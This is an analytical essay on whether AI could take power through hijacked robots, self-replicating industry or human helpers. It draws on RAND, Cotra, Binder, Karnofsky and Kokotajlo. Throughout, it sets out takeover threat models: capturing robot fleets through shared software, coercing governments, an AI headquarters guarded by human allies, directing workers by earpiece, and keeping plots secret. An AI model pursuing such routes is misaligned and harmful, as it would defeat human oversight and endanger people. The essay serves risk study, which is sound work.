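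Strict obedience to the law also has a drawback. Filan pointed out that American independence was presumably illegal under British law, and that a country whose machines always enforced the law might become too stable. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. Human soldiers decide whom to support during a constitutional crisis, but an army of robots would need some answer built in beforehand.

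A powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even safeguards that a determined leader could remove would prevent some attempts. That is plausible for a cautious politician, but less reassuring in a war, when a government can present each removal as a military necessity.

### A software update away

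Most robots do not belong to an army. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from hostile control. The paper covers machines such as self-driving cars, delivery drones and household robots, but not robots that an enemy state builds for war.

Robots run on software that attackers may be able to enter. Many robots share the same software, so one flaw can expose all of them. A sufficiently capable AI could find such flaws and then direct the captured machines intelligently. In one worst-case scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, disrupting a third of American container shipping capacity. The attacker might be a state or an AI acting for itself.

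The warning depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. According to the paper, experts do not agree on when AGI will arrive, and robots and AI users far outnumber the US government's civilian and military workforce. But this comparison is a weak measure of fighting power, because a car or a warehouse robot is a poor substitute for a soldier.

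There is good evidence that shared software is a common weakness. In early 2026 an engineer found that the credentials for his own robot vacuum also gave him access to nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, including their cameras and microphones (Popular Science, *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*). He had only wanted to steer his vacuum with a PlayStation controller (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) surveyed six major four-legged robot platforms and found that security varied widely between them, but that one manufacturer's flaws affected its entire fleet.

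A similar weakness has appeared in the war in Ukraine. In July 2025 hackers breached the servers that distribute "1001", software that adapts consumer drones for the Russian army. They put false messages on operators' terminals and shut the system down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer* reported that almost 200,000 Russian drones had the software by March of that year. The developers told operators to disconnect their terminals. They later checked the software installed during the week before the attack and found no changes, according to an analysis published by Tufts University.

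If the developers' account is right, the attack interrupted updates without giving the hackers command of any drones. The Record reported that other hackers claimed later that month to have stopped thousands of drones from reaching the front by attacking a Russian manufacturer, but that the company told a Russian news channel it was working normally. Disrupting the supply of drones is easier than commanding them, because the attacker does not need to keep control after the owners notice.

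Anthropic, Google and Meta confirmed in 2026 that their AI models had entered real outside systems during tests. To turn a robot fleet into a fighting force, an AI would also have to control thousands of machines at once and keep their owners from disconnecting them.

Vermeer and colleagues propose designing robots to be harder to take over. Robots could accept updates only while parked and plugged in at an authorised station, and could ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorised controllers. They could run specialised onboard software instead of AGI. A robot that malfunctioned would move to a safe place and shut down. Manufacturers would give each robot only the strength, speed and computing power it needed, since a hacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. Governments could ban weapons on civilian robots.

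Wired updates would stop an outsider from sending false instructions by radio, but would not help if the attacker had corrupted the manufacturer's official update. The paper also concedes that most restrictions have an economic price. Buyers want humanoids because they can do many jobs, which would also make them useful to an attacker.

### What captured robots would still need

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a rogue weapon is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe, because it soon runs out of fuel, ammunition and maintenance. This argument is persuasive for a single machine and for any force that has to fight for months, but it is weaker for a coup, which might be over before any batteries ran down.

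Today's military drones also have protections that nobody designed with a disloyal AI in mind, and automation would remove some of them.

| Fact about today's drones | How it limits a hostile AI | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Crews usually fit the warhead shortly before launch | A drone in storage usually cannot attack | Factories could deliver armed drones in sealed launchers |
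| People carry, charge and repair the drones | Crews can stop work | Robots could do the routine jobs first and repairs much later |
| Ukraine's drone forces fly more than 250 models | One software flaw exposes only part of the force | Swarms and shared guidance kits favour common software |
| Jamming and fibre-optic cables keep many drones off networks | An outside AI cannot reach them in flight | An AI on board would need no connection |

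Isolation from networks is a strong protection against an outside AI. A fibre-optic drone is controlled through a cable, so an outside AI could reach it only through the equipment on the ground. Such drones are common enough that a Ukrainian official, cited by the Institute for the Study of War in 2025, named them as a main reason aid had trouble reaching three towns in the east. But isolation does not protect against a disloyal AI that the army itself has installed in the drone, and it makes that AI harder to switch off.

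The need for crews limits both kinds of AI and is probably the most important protection for now. Armies have good reasons to stop relying on crews, since automation saves soldiers' lives and standard software is cheaper to maintain. An army that did so would need to add other safeguards at the same time, but in wartime it might not wait for them.

Even a fully automated force would dwindle without new supplies. Suppose an AI captured 200,000 FPV drones, all armed and ready to fly. At Ukraine's rate of more than twenty drones built per casualty, they would kill or severely wound fewer than 10,000 soldiers. Surprise might multiply that number several times, but the AI would still have no drones left afterward. Reusable robots would last longer, but not indefinitely.

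An AI might therefore use captured machines to frighten a government into giving in, and then rely on people to keep things running. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a fictional story in which two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots, and a large minority of people side with them. These supporters help the AIs win the war that follows, and only then do the AIs build a robot economy that needs no humans. The story is not evidence, but it illustrates how much a captured force might depend on human allies.

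Even human rulers can't be sure that people will cooperate with them. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread that people stopped going along with it. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused, but it would need machines for farms, power stations and factories as well as for the army.

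## How fast could AI and robots build an army of their own?

Without human labour, an AI would need other machines to supply and repair a captured robot force. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines the end point as a population of AI systems, and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

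### What a self-sufficient force would need

Weapons are a small part of what such a force would need. Robots would also have to maintain generators, power lines and buildings, and other machines would have to make parts for the robots. For a while the AIs could multiply by making their own software more efficient. After that, Cotra writes, they would need more chips. That would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers with lithography machines and building power stations to run the finished chips. A war would also require explosives, motors and batteries, which drones use up by the million.

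An AI that knew how to do all this would also need robots already in place. If people were still running the power stations when they vanished, even a very capable AI might not manage to build robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects no more than a couple of years to pass between AI being able to do this work and actually doing it, because AI companies and chipmakers want to produce faster and more cheaply.

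In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls the first threshold "adequacy", the point at which machines can keep an industry going without people, however badly. Tractors and harvesters multiply what a farm produces, but without people to operate them the farm would harvest nothing. She expects AI research to reach adequacy before AI production does. The remaining work would then mostly be putting AI into enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

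### Ten years or fifty

In a 2026 debate with Lee for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra again thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about whether software or hardware holds robots back. Cotra leans towards software, which she thinks also held back self-driving cars. If she is right, better software would make many existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware falls short too, especially the hands. A robot can dance, because dancing is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, which a human hand judges using a great many touch sensors. Still, he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them,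 for example by giving them bigger knobs.

Lee's argument that robots wear out is harder to answer. A human body can work for decades and heals when cut. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Lee once wrote that Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunches along pavements, seemed about to appear everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that maintenance and thin profits held them back.

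To make chips, AI would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the equipment and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants, because specialists know which settings each machine needs. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this work because chips are so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could start from the textbooks and improve by trial and error. The first reply is stronger, but only if the specialists are still there to teach the AI, so it makes a gradual commercial handover more plausible than a sudden seizure of the plants.

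Cotra sees a second route, in which superintelligent AI invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability, but Lee suspects the technology would take decades to develop.

### How Binder arrives at a yearly doubling

If capable robots arrived, they could help build more robots, and this might lead to an industrial explosion, which is very fast growth in physical output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses ordinary government statistics to estimate how fast that growth would be. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology.

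The calculation starts with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables cover 402 industries and show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The latest detailed tables are for 2017. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

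In the technical article *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder then keeps 398 of the industries and replaces their workers with two new industries, one that makes robots and one that supplies computing. The 398 buy from these two instead of hiring people. In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs day and night.

Finally, the model reinvests everything. Output can then go only into materials, replacements for worn-out equipment, and new capacity. Let **x** be the list of every industry's yearly output, and let the tables **A**, **D** and **K** give the materials, replacements and capital needed per unit of output. Then

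**x** = **Ax** + **Dx** + **K** d**x**/dt.

If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then d**x**/dt = *g***x**, and so

*g***Kx** = **x** − **Ax** − **Dx**.

Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with every output above zero, and its *g* is the fastest growth the economy can sustain.

For example, suppose an economy makes only machines, and producing $1 of them a year uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacements, and requires 60 cents of installed machinery. That leaves 40 cents a year to add to the 60 cents of machinery. The growth rate is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67 a year, so output doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.67, or just over a year.

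With the real tables, *g* is 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, a doubling every 15 months. If they run as hard as they could in a national emergency, *g* is 0.79, a doubling every ten and a half months. Allowing for poorer ores, costlier energy and construction delays lowers the emergency rate to 0.59, a doubling about every 14 months.

Real economies take decades to double because people consume about four-fifths of what they make, and because extra factories would have no workers to staff them. Robots would remove the labor shortage, but they wouldn't reduce consumption. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months.

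Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also estimates that self-replicating robots would take about a year to double for the first time. One of its two methods starts from American manufacturers' annual output, which is worth about half of their physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which the paper shortens to account for night shifts and better management. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting this method, so the agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks.

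### Why the first years would be slower

Today's economy is poorly suited to such growth because it produces plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools and metals that new factories need. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models a shift in production toward what those factories need, while holding consumption at its present level. In the model, machinery output doubles within months. Energy takes longest to expand because it is already a large industry and power stations are expensive.

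| Energy output compared with today | Years needed at present factory hours | Years needed at emergency hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that a new factory starts working the day somebody pays for it. With a half-year construction delay and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years even at emergency hours, and the second takes another 2.3 years. In the emergency case, the number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million around the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. That is far more than the 6.8 million ground robots that might occupy a country the size of the United States, but the model's robots work in factories, and sending any of them on patrol would slow the growth.

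*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* argues that existing methods, adapted to cheap robot labour, could cut the doubling time to four to eight months. Factories would do without offices and driver's cabs, and builders would choose cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Some industries would return to methods from as far back as 1947, which used more labour and less machinery. The article calls these changes a "grab bag" of effects. The savings on offices are easy to believe, but the shorter-lived equipment depends on engineering that nobody has worked out in detail.

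### Can AI that works remotely also run robots?

All these growth rates assume that AI can do the physical work. Binder argues that an AI that can do every remote job, from mechanical engineering to animation, must already have mastered spatial reasoning, real-time control and learning on the job, the skills robots need. People have done skilled work through machines since the late 1940s, when they began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

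The hooks are good evidence that a clever operator can do a lot with a crude hand. Remote manipulators are weaker evidence, because people used them mainly where nobody could go in person, and accepted the expense. Binder's conclusion is also close to being true by definition, because "every remote job" includes steering a machine from a distance. An AI could do nearly all office work, where it has time to think before it types, and still be unable to steer a robot well enough to free a jammed conveyor belt. In that case, the industrial explosion might begin years after AI had transformed desk jobs.

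The price of robots matters much less. At $30 an hour, a robot working around the clock does about $260,000 worth of work a year, so a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in just over two years. Lee's objection about repairs is more serious. A robot that broke down every week would do about $5,000 worth of work between failures, so each repair would have to cost less than that, and another robot would have to be able to make the repair.

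Binder accepts that machines may be unable to do some tasks, but thinks this would matter little at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers displaced from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is persuasive for an economy that pays willing employees, but it gives much weaker support for a fast build-up by an AI at war with them. If the remaining 5% of the work is spread across mines, power stations and repair shops, the people doing it could stop production by staying at home.

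Tables in dollars can also understate the importance of a cheap but essential part, such as the Chinese magnets in most drone motors. The technical model leaves out trade when it calculates the maximum growth rate, so it shows that a country has the resources to make everything itself, but not how soon it could start. One commenter on the first technical article similarly argued that advanced chips have long lead times and might become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital needed and that building more plants can make up for delays, but conceded not having investigated this in detail.

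The technical model also places the computers that control the robots in data centres. That would work in a factory with a good network connection, but a robot fighting under jamming would have to carry its own computer.

### How many robots the world makes now

Most robots that do physical work today are industrial robots, typically arms that weld, lift or assemble in one place. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and had 5 million in use, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026.

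| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | Almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | Almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | Over 600,000 | +11% |

These machines could help make military robots, though they would be useless as soldiers themselves. China installs more than nine times as many as the United States. The federation expects 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029, which is steady rather than explosive growth.

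Humanoids are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Companies installed about 16,000 in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Fortune (2026) cites a lower count of just over 13,000. Of those, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

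Counts for the first half of 2026 disagree more widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide totals of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 and attributed 77.9% of them to China, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers' share was above 97% by the lowest count. IDC's percentage may be lower because it counted where buyers were as well as who built the robots.

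Humanoid robot shipments kept growing over the summer. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

Lee said in the debate that rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots, even ones that were "not amazing", would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were almost four times those of a year earlier, which is some evidence against him. But only 13% went into manufacturing and 5% into warehousing and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), and DIGITIMES names shops, theme parks and public venues as the main sources of growth. A robot that greets visitors does not need a mechanic's dexterity, and staff can send it away for repair when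 it breaks.

### From 20,000 robots a year to 10 million

Suppose that companies make 20,000 humanoid robots a year, slightly more than in 2025, and that output doubles every year. Annual output would reach 40,000 after one year, 640,000 after five and 10.24 million after nine. For any other constant doubling time, reaching 10 million a year would take about nine times that long.

The next table applies this to several growth rates. Most come from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI.

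| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time from 20,000 a year to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Humanoids, 2022–2025 | 4.5 years |
| 8 months | American fighter planes in the Second World War | 6 years |
| 10 months | Four-legged robots, 2022–2025 | 7.5 years |
| 1 year | Roughly Binder's automated economy | 9 years |
| 2 years | Roughly the same economy without fossil fuels | 18 years |
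| 98 months | Industrial arms, 2022–2025 | 73 years |

The starting point matters less than the growth rate. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid shipments in 2026, and starting from there would save only 1.3 years if the number doubled every year. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts over 510,000 a year by 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year, which is close to a yearly doubling.

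It is also compatible with Lee's view of manufacturing. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots, and production of 50,000 robots a year would reach 100 million a year after eleven doublings. His dates are much later than Cotra's mostly because he does not think anyone is close to that prototype.

A shortage of parts could interrupt the doubling. Most parts are plentiful, but each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière assume that six of these are planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Doubling every year from 20,000 humanoids would reach that limit in under five years. They also assume simple hands, and hands as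 complex as those of Tesla's Optimus could triple the number of reducers needed. However, they expect suppliers to expand, since making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking.

### What a wartime conversion could achieve

Governments have forced this kind of growth before. The Second World War raised the annual growth of American fighter plane output from 25% to 180%, and of tank output from about 160% to 350%. Even with government money and wartime urgency, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry.

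Denain and Rivière imagine a similar surge in demand for robots at the end of 2027, after robots learn to do most manual work. Much of 2028 would go into building factories. They think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusually good luck. They assume that humans do all the management and labor, so the later stages could go faster if robots helped build robots.

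Converting car plants would help most in the West, where a new factory takes two years or more, compared with six to nine months in China at best. Refitting an American car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* compares car and robot production by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each, while a robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of that production by weight switched to robots, the factories would make about 840 million a year. Metal and factory space are therefore not the limit, but those robots would need about 5 billion planetary reducers a year, some 1,700 times present output.

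Mass-producing humanoid robots would take surprisingly few workers. Making 10 million a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, not counting workers at suppliers. A government could easily find that many people, but an AI acting against the government would have to recruit them or build and run the factories without them.

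### In secret or for profit

A robot army would be difficult to build in secret because it would be large well before it was finished. An AI that began with 1,000 hidden robots and doubled them every year would need more than 13 years to reach 10 million. Three years before reaching that number, it would already have 1.25 million, along with the steelworks, mines and power stations that support them. People who discovered the army then would face an eighth of its final force and have three years before it was complete. If the robots doubled every four months, the fast end of Binder's estimate for existing methods, people would have one year.

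An open build-up would not require such patience. The second technical article estimates that investing 0.1% of national output a year in autonomous factories could double that output in about twelve years, and that investing 13% would double it in about five. If a robot repaid its cost in weeks, investors would put in that money for the profit, without any plot.

Binder thinks such a build-up would be very hard to stop. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States held back, China could pull ahead. With production doubling every year, a two-year lead would give China four times the output, including of weapons. Todd is less certain and notes that a massive public backlash could keep robots out of many uses. Binder also gives too little weight to how few countries make essential parts such as advanced chips and strong magnets. The handful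 of governments that control the supply could delay another country's build-up for years. But they would have to agree to do so, and they also have the most to gain from building robots themselves.

A profitable build-up is therefore the more likely route to a robot force that could keep operating without human suppliers, and it would give less warning than a secret build-up. A car company replacing its welders with robots, or a mining company replacing its drivers, would look like ordinary business. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered jobs throughout the AI supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. Neither a government nor an AI could then be sure what would happen if those people stopped working.

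## Could an AI take over without robots?

An AI without robots might seize power years before it was self-sufficient if enough workers took its money, believed its lies or gave in to its threats. The people who still do scattered jobs in power stations, mines and chip plants could stop it by staying at home, and the bottleneck argument assumes that they would.

### Three hundred million remote workers

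Holden Karnofsky argued in Cold Takes in 2022 that AI could take over without robots. He assumes an AI that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, but not superintelligence, and supposes it arrives around 2036. Training it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetical operations, and running one copy would take about 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained the AI could therefore supply 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of its work, or roughly 300 million years, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, and Karnofsky thinks their number could reach billions.

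Karnofsky's AIs would still be software, and people could switch off their computers, so they first need a safe building. Human allies acquire the property and servers, so the "AI headquarters" officially belongs to people. In time it has enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The AIs also build robots and other military equipment, but mostly after they have money, helpers and somewhere to work.

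Electricity limits how many copies one site could run. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts, so it could run ten copies at best. Running all 300 million copies would take 30 million of these chips and 21 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large nuclear reactors. A million copies would need 70 megawatts, which a single large data centre can draw, and newer chips use less power for the same work. A headquarters could therefore run a very large number of copies, but it would still depend on the grid, a cooling system and the people who repair both.

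Karnofsky's biggest assumption is that AIs all over the world would coordinate against people, and he leaves the reasons for later articles. He answers the objection that rival companies and governments would have their own AIs by saying that this offers no protection if all the AIs are on the same side. That is true, but it only restates the assumption. If some AIs stayed loyal, they could help people find the others and shut them down.

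### Ordinary weapons and Spanish conquerors

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI could take over without new inventions, using existing kinds of weapons and a better strategy. They think defeating people would be easier than automating the economy so that the AI can survive without them. They also expect people to help gladly with the automation because it is profitable.

Software can already do physical damage through machines that others built. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. But Iran kept the plant and replaced the centrifuges. Such sabotage can weaken a government without putting anyone else in charge. And if a hostile AI would need ordinary weapons, laboratories and factories to be dangerous, people at least know to guard them.

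The usual historical precedent is the European conquests of the early sixteenth century. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines three commanders who defeated much larger powers with better but far from overwhelming technology.

| Commander | His own soldiers | Local help | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 in the final assault | 80,000–200,000 allied warriors | Some allies deserted, and he had to fight his way out of the capital |
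| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at first | A captured emperor, Inca generals and a puppet ruler | The puppet, Manco Inca, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Allies gained from local conflicts | Rivals at home had him demoted |

Spaniards made up only about 1% of the force that took the Aztec capital. Most of the others fought because they resented Aztec rule. This weakens Timothy B. Lee's argument that an AI would start with no friends, because Cortés started with none in Mexico either. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two groups of people, one advised by AIs. That group wins, and by the end the AIs have become the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

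The comparison has limits, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests may require a period of chaos, but withdrew it after reading more. A more important difference is that the conquerors had a small armed force of their own. Pizarro's men seized the emperor themselves, and Cortés could punish an ally who broke a promise. An AI without robots would need people to carry out even that first act of force.

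Securing the conquests also took longer than starting them. The Spanish did not fully dominate the Inca empire until 1572, forty years after Pizarro landed, and Afonso never tried to rule the empires whose ports he took.

### Workers with cameras and earpieces

An AI that ruled through people would need labourers as well as soldiers. In their debate, Ajeya Cotra and Lee discussed workers who wear head-mounted cameras and take instructions from an AI through earpieces. The AI would supply the expertise, so an unskilled person could do a chip technician's job. Cotra asked whether a thousand such workers might sustain a population of AIs many years before robots could do so alone.

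Lee accepted that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything a person can at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand human bodies were enough, he argued, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

Cotra explained that she meant thousands of people working alongside millions of robots, doing the odd jobs the robots could not. Lee still disagreed, because those jobs are spread across the world. Their estimates for the present are closer. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, so the disagreement is mainly about how far automation can reduce that number before it reaches zero.

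Lee also doubts that people would put up with such an arrangement. An AI could tell a worker through an earpiece which valve to turn, but to get him to turn it, the AI would have to pay him, appeal to a cause he believed in, or have other people threaten him.

Most of the workers an AI would need already have jobs in mines, power stations and factories, so it would only have to keep them from leaving, not recruit tens of millions of followers. Most people in the countries Germany occupied during the Second World War kept working, whatever they thought of the Germans, because they had families to feed. To refuse en masse, workers would have to strike widely and long enough to stop the power stations, which would also cut off electricity to their own homes.

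### How helpers betray a plot

Secrecy gets harder as the number of helpers grows. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that *n* people all keep the secret for a year is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten people, 37% for a hundred and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand. Even if each person's chance of exposing it were 0.1%, a thousand people would have only a 37% chance of keeping the secret for a year.

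The risk to the AI is lower than this suggests if most of its helpers think they have ordinary jobs, since they have nothing to confess, and higher if banks, suppliers or neighbours notice something odd. Exposure also does less harm to an AI that is already too dangerous to attack, which is why the headquarters matters so much to Karnofsky's argument.

Helpers may change sides even when there is no secret left to keep. Cortés lost allies during the war, and Manco Inca was a useful puppet for the Spanish until he escaped. An AI would have trouble convincing people that they would have a good position after its victory, because they could see that it would need them less each year. They would therefore have a reason to leave early, while leaving could still do damage.

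Directing thousands of people for years would also take abilities that AI lacked in September 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists planning long-term without supervision and accessing real-world systems among the things AI would have to get much better at.

### How hard RAND thinks extinction would be

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about whether AI could kill everyone, which is much harder than taking power. Michael Vermeer and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate heating of the climate, but not whether it would try.

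As Vermeer explained in Scientific American, they concluded that an AI would need four things and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people

An AI would not necessarily need robots to meet the second requirement. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report says an AI spreading a disease would need either human help or generally capable robots. The fourth requirement is harder to meet because the infrastructure that AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, and the AI would still have to reach isolated survivors.

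Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of its victims would leave more than 800,000 people alive even if it infected everyone, and says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team could rule out extinction by nuclear war but not by disease. It also considered extreme heating a real threat to human survival, though it was unclear how AI would contribute. Vermeer concludes that causing extinction would be immensely challenging but not impossible, and that the uncertain risk does not justify halting AI development.

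The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 7,800 inhabitants of the country. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked over anything it did next. It could also hire people for physical work instead of waiting for robots.

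The objection is right that takeover is different from extinction, but Rotterdam is a poor example of a takeover without an army. Germany bombed the city on the fifth day of its invasion, when its troops were already deep inside the Netherlands. Those troops stayed for the occupation, and Dutch officials and police kept doing much of the daily work of government. An AI with bombers but no ground forces might have obtained the same surrender, but would then have depended even more on those officials and police.

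### Seizing power, keeping it and killing everyone

People can supply most of what an AI needs to seize power, but they cannot help it outlive them.

| Aim | Physical means | Could people supply them? |
|---|---|---|
| Seize power | A credible threat, or armed forces and police who obey | Yes |
| Keep power | Policing, electricity, chips and repairs for as long as the AI rules | Yes, if enough of them keep working |
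| Kill everyone and survive | A self-sufficient economy and a way to reach scattered survivors | No, because the AI must replace them all first |

People might also lose control without any AI taking power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so an AI could reduce people's control just by disrupting the food supply. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon have modelled a slower loss, in which people hand more and more decisions to machines. Both could happen without a robot force, but they would not be military takeovers.

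Nuclear or biological weapons could replace an army only in the first row of the table, by frightening a government into surrender. But an AI that relied on human power stations would risk destroying itself if it carried out its largest threats, so a government that knew this might refuse to give in. A smaller threat, against one city far from the AI's suppliers, would be easier to believe.

The same dependence gives an AI a reason to spare people. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies during a transition. He still guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Most of that 25% comes from the period after the takeover, when AI-run industry might expand until people could no longer live on Earth. He calls these low-effort notes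 on a very speculative topic. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly.

Greenblatt also thinks weaker AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning. But a weaker AI would probably also need more human workers, so killing people could cut off its supply of electricity and spare parts.

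An AI could combine these aims by pursuing them in order. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin imagines an AI that first gains power in one country with human help and rules through human puppets. It then builds robots there, including humanoids to operate machines designed for people, and only afterwards turns on the rest of the world. Turchin guesses that the building might take about a year, though the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world's. That looks far too fast, since Binder's automated economy takes about a year to double once. The robot economy would need several doublings, so the AI would have to rule through people for years.
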